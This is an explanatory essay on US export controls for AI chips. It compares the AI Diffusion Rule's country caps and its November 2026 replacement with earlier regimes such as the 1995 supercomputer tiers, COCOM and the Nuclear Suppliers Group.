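The nuclear suppliers can do without quotas because inspectors can check what happens to the material in a reactor. Another reactor under inspection adds some risk but does not by itself give its owner a bomb. With AI chips, quantity is a large part of the risk, since 50,000 chips can train a model that 500 cannot. It is also harder to tell from outside what a chip is computing. BIS came closest to the nuclear approach with its conditions for validated end users, who could receive more chips if they accepted inspection and restrictions on use.

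### The supercomputer controls of 1995

The United States had tried country tiers for computers before. In October 1995, President Clinton announced export rules for high-performance computers that sorted countries into four tiers. Officials measured the computers' performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

| Tier in 1995 | Examples | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No |
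| 2 | South Korea, Poland, Hungary, most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; above 2,000 for military buyers and those linked to weapons proliferation |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | In effect, an embargo |

Poland was also in the second tier in 1996, but the limits then applied to the speed of each machine. A Polish university could buy any number of computers below 10,000 MTOPS.

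Ordinary computers soon reached the thresholds, so the government raised the tier 3 limit several times. By early 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the original limit for civilian buyers. A law for the 1998 fiscal year had slowed these increases by requiring the president to report to Congress before each one. The requirement long outlasted the original tiers. In 2016, the president sent Congress another such report before the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the performance limit for computers, by then measured in a different unit.

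In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, identified a problem besides faster machines. It concluded that the controls were ineffective because a country could link many slower, uncontrolled computers to match the performance of a controlled one. BIS's caps partly addressed this problem by counting total TPP, so a buyer would have gained nothing by dividing a large order for controlled chips into smaller machines.

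### Could a fixed cap last?

Harithas argued in the CSIS paper that the caps would allow fewer chips as chips improved. The performance of AI hardware had doubled every 1.9 years, according to the research group Epoch AI. On that trend, Harithas estimated that the cap of 50,000 H100s would allow only about 6,400 2027-era chips.

The chip count is misleading on its own, because each of those later chips is much more powerful. A cap of 790 million TPP allows the same total computing power whichever model a country buys. A hospital that needs a fixed amount of computing to analyse scans would need fewer chips in 2027 and use no more of the cap than before.

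BIS calculates a chip's TPP using whichever number format gives the highest result. For the GB300 this is its 4-bit speed of 15,000 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 60,000. But the Institute for Progress found that AI companies still mostly trained models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and the GB300's 8-bit speed is only 5,000 trillion. A country that filled its cap with GB300s would therefore have had about a third less 8-bit computing power than if it had filled it with H100s, although each GB300 would have been faster and might have been cheaper to run.

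A fixed cap shrinks relative to the world's stock of chips, so a country held to one falls further behind the frontier each year. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that the total computing power of Nvidia's two main generations of AI chips roughly tripled during 2025. A country with 49,900 H100s would have had about 1.4% of that computing power at the start of the year and 0.5% at the end.

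BIS clearly expected this growth, since its schedule for national validated end users increased eightfold between early 2025 and 2027 to keep pace with the largest clusters. The country cap did not increase. This difference may have been deliberate, because BIS wanted the cap to encourage companies to apply for validated status, and that incentive would have grown every quarter. The supercomputer controls suggest that annual reviews of the country cap would have led to repeated increases, with exporters pressing for each one.

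Limits on individual chips have become outdated in the same way. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that US export controls were producing a 23.6-fold performance gap, which policy changes proposed around that time could reduce to 3.54-fold. Percentage limits avoid most of this problem. A universal validated end user could have expanded in Poland whenever it expanded at home, without a change to the regulation.

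### The dispute over caps

John Villasenor argued in a January 2025 essay for the Brookings Institution that the rule would undermine American leadership in AI, partly because countries facing caps would look for other suppliers. Malaysia had the most obvious reason to do so, as CSIS expected it to be the hardest-hit country because its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027.

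In the short term there was hardly anyone else to buy from. The Institute for Progress estimated that China would make only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026, and that Huawei would have no rival to the H200 before late 2027. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* compared the best chips from different makers each year and found Nvidia's lead narrowing, but not enough to force a major shift in the market. The Brookings argument is stronger over a decade than over the three years BIS had planned for. A government deciding where to build data centres might reasonably avoid depending on a supplier whose regulators could cap the number of chips it buys.

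Supporters of the caps were more worried about smuggling. The CSIS paper, although critical of the rule, explains their reasoning that American officials cannot watch every data centre but can reduce the surplus of chips in countries from which some might reach China. Malaysia also illustrates this side of the argument, because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of capacity there by 2027. Leasing would have let the company use chips that it could not import, without smuggling them.

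Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to curbing smuggling and urged the Trump administration to keep it. Anthropic develops AI models in the United States, so it had a commercial interest in limits on foreign rivals' computing power. The comment proposed letting tier 2 countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments, but lowering the quantity that tier 2 buyers could receive without a licence. It also asked for more money for enforcement.

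The proposal on small orders addressed a weakness. A smuggler who set up several apparently unrelated companies could have ordered up to 1,699 H100s a year for each, with no licence review and no effect on the country cap. A lower limit would have made this slower and more expensive. It would also have required more universities and hospitals to apply for licences, which BIS had created the exception to avoid.

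## Getting other governments to apply the controls

A control on chips or machine tools fails if the buyer can get the same goods from a country that does not apply it. COCOM's members and the nuclear suppliers dealt with this by agreeing to apply common controls, while BIS claimed jurisdiction over chips made abroad.

### COCOM and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

COCOM's unanimity rule slowed decisions, but it gave members some assurance that their competitors would face the same limits. If a French company lost a Soviet order for an embargoed machine tool, a Japanese company was not supposed to take it. That assurance depended on Japanese officials enforcing the embargo, because COCOM had no inspectors, police or courts of its own.

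Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, shipped eight large computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied controllers for them. The most advanced machines could move along nine axes, and a Leningrad shipyard used them to shape submarine propellers. Precisely cut propellers make less noise, so submarines are harder to track. COCOM embargoed such machines, but Toshiba Machine had described them in its export papers as a simpler model that the rules allowed.

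Hitori Kumagai, who had worked in Moscow for Wako Koeki, a trading company that helped arrange the deal, exposed the sale in a letter to COCOM in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denials. American officials then collected more evidence and pressed the Japanese and Norwegian governments, and police in both countries investigated in 1987. The Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had also supplied controllers for machine tools that firms in other COCOM countries had sold to the Soviet Union.

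A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two employees suspended sentences. The United States reacted much more harshly. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the parent company's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and barred both parent companies from US government contracts, with some exceptions. An earlier Senate version of the ban would have covered all Toshiba products, but American companies that depended on Toshiba parts lobbied against it. Japan and Norway both tightened their export laws.

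American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter. The machines probably helped, but the Soviet navy had begun to put quieter submarines into service before the machines arrived. The case is better evidence of how hard the embargo was to enforce. COCOM's members had agreed on it, but one of them still failed to detect a false description of the machines until a foreign government intervened. The United States could punish the companies only because they wanted to sell to Americans.

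COCOM lost its purpose when the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Western governments were soon giving Russia economic aid, and the Europeans saw little reason to let other members veto their sales to Russia. The members agreed in late 1993 to end the committee, and it closed on 31 March 1994. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996. Russia was a member, and no government could veto another's sales.

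### China's reactors in Pakistan

The Toshiba case involved a company that deceived its government. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has had a harder problem with China, whose government approved the disputed sales itself.

Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines rule out selling it reactors. China had built one power reactor at Chashma and agreed to build a second before it joined the group in 2004. The other participants accepted the second as an existing commitment. In 2010 China confirmed that it would supply two more and argued that its older cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States replied that the new reactors needed an exemption by consensus, like the one India had received in 2008, but China did not request one.

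Participants discussed the sale at their 2010 meeting in New Zealand but took no action against it. The third and fourth reactors at Chashma began supplying electricity in 2016 and 2017. China has since built two larger reactors near Karachi, and work on a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

The IAEA inspects the reactors that China supplied, but Pakistan gained nuclear trade without opening its other facilities to inspection, the concession that the 1992 condition was meant to obtain. The group decides by consensus, so China could have blocked any collective decision against itself. Other governments could have imposed their own penalties, but they had much larger interests at stake in their relations with China. The exemption for India also made the American objection harder to press, since Pakistan could ask why its neighbour deserved better terms.

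### Reactions to the AI Diffusion Rule

The European Commission objected to the AI Diffusion Rule on the day it was announced. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen and Šefčovič said they had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to working with the next one.

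The limits applied to 17 of the EU's 27 members. *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (Science|Business, 2025) reported that officials and researchers feared the rule would disrupt plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs) warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, complained that the United States was treating NATO allies unequally.

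American chipmakers also protested. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", and eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden’s AI chip sales restrictions* lists the Semiconductor Industry Association among the critics. Both had sales to lose, but their opposition mattered because they could lobby the government that had written the rule.

Judging from its procedures, COCOM would have let France or Germany reject a list that divided the EU, and the United States would then have had to change the list or do without a common one. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the two governments could send comments to BIS, but the Europeans' best chance of a different outcome was the change of president a week after the rule was announced.

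### Non-enforcement and separate deals

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), officials said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The last objection was close to what the Baltic governments had argued. The administration promised a replacement, and Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule* reported that it planned to negotiate with countries individually.

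The largest deals were in the Gulf. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a large AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. At 60,000 TPP a chip, each authorisation came to 2.1 billion TPP, over two and a half times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country. The rule could also have allowed quantities this large, but only for a validated end user that met published security conditions. G42 and Humain negotiated their terms with Washington, as G42 had done before the rule.

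The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce argued that it had only begun the rescission process and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but concluded that the blanket decision not to enforce was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it. GAO also confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect a year after BIS had stopped enforcing it.

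This caused confusion about the licence requirement that BIS had applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since 2023, which the AI Diffusion Rule had moved to a different part of the regulations. Companies asked BIS whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). In guidance on 31 May, BIS said that exporters should keep applying for these licences, but that legitimate data centre operators could go on using chips they already had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

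Attempts to replace the rule went slowly. Commerce proposed a new tiered licensing plan in March 2026 and dropped it little more than a week later after the American AI industry objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. In August the same outlet relayed a report that officials were drafting a narrower rule on renting chips remotely, aimed at data centres in countries such as Thailand and Singapore.

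### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around controls on physical shipments.

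Renting computing power had been a gap in the controls. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing it over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule mostly leaves that interpretation in place and controls the chips instead. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. That is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Morrison Foerster explain that the limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several buildings. The limit also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already exceeded it have 90 days to obtain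 a licence.

The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips abroad to choose which videos TikTok's users see, but it would need a licensed supplier to train a large language model on rented chips.

BIS also replaced the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips with a list of destinations, restoring licensing for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) attributes the choice to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick,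 who determined that these five posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

Buyers in the five added countries do not need a licence if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the seller reports the transactions each month. In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) welcomes this as an advantage for American companies over foreign competitors. Those competitors include companies from allied countries. A Japanese cloud company building in Malaysia, for example, needs a licence, but an American one does not. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, both could have applied for the same worldwide approval.

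The table compares the terms of the two regulations for several buyers.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | No licence for small orders; larger ones counted against a national cap | No licence because of the destination |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Same as Poland | Licence needed; no national cap |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | Up to 7% of its computing power, if approved as a universal validated end user | No licence; monthly reports by the seller |
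| Emirati company in the United Arab Emirates | Same as Poland | Licence needed; no national cap |
| Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia | No general licence requirement for renting | The data centre's supplier needs a licence above 12,000,000 TPP |

Poland and the Baltic states therefore got what they had asked for, while Malaysia and Brazil moved from the large middle group into a much smaller group under suspicion. The 7% limit would no longer apply to Oracle's investment in Malaysia, which CSIS had expected to exceed it.

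The new rule removed the country caps, the validated end user programme for data centres, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster note that it kept two important provisions: the licence exception that lets manufacturers and warehouses hold chips before sending them on to customers, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Because of that scope, BIS still claims jurisdiction over a Taiwanese-made chip sold in Poland, although it does not ordinarily require a licence for the sale.

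American officials also put pressure on governments directly. They said they would watch for countries that tolerated evasion. Stan lists the possible penalties as import restrictions, new licence requirements and additions to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Congress had punished Toshiba and Kongsberg for breaking an embargo their governments had agreed to, whereas Malaysia could face penalties under a rule it had no part in making. Malaysia can submit comments until 19 January 2027.

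### Proposals for a chip agreement among allies

Some experts would rather have an agreement closer to COCOM. Emily Weinstein, of Georgetown University, and Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, argued for a new multilateral system in *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022). The practical argument is that the United States does not control every part of the supply chain. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* notes that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and that Japan is a major supplier of chipmaking equipment. If these countries sell China the equipment to make its own chips, limits on finished Nvidia chips will matter less each year. An American official told Reuters in 2022 that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time" unless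 others joined.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is poorly suited to getting other governments to apply these controls. CSIS explains that its members usually add items only once a year and must all agree, so a new control can take up to three years. Russia is a member and can block any proposal. The founding document also forbids directing the arrangement against any state or group of states, which rules out a list aimed at China. Allies have begun to work around the arrangement by coordinating controls informally without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

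Sceptics can point to CSIS's finding that no ally had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU and its members had no list of restricted foreign companies and had to use sanctions law instead, while Japan's list covered only companies linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allied rules on how buyers use unlisted goods were mostly just as narrow. A government with only these powers could require a licence for a chip shipment to China but might struggle to stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting chips to a Chinese company.

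Allies have imposed controls despite these gaps in their legal powers. The Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023 under an article of EU law that lets members control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan restricted 23 types of equipment under a law first passed in 1949. CSIS concluded that missing powers alone could not explain why allies had done less than the United States, and that their willingness and enforcement capacity also mattered. Parliaments can also pass new laws, as Japan's did after the Toshiba case.

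Other governments' unwillingness is the harder obstacle. COCOM's European members were within reach of the Soviet army, yet they argued constantly about the industrial list. Few of today's allies see Chinese AI as a comparable danger, and many sell a great deal to China. Beijing also threatens retaliation. CSIS quotes China's ambassador to the Netherlands as warning that China "won't just swallow" Dutch alignment with American controls.

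American policy has also made the request harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) eased the review of licences for some chips to China. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese orders while Nvidia sought permission to sell chips there. Under COCOM's rules, the Dutch could have vetoed such a sale. A new agreement on the same terms would therefore also limit the United States, including its freedom to make separate deals like those in the Gulf.

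An agreement limited to chipmaking equipment looks more achievable than a full successor to COCOM. Only a few countries would need to join, and the Netherlands and Japan have already shown they can impose the controls. Finished chips would be harder to control, because buyers can resell them or rent them out in almost any country with a data centre.
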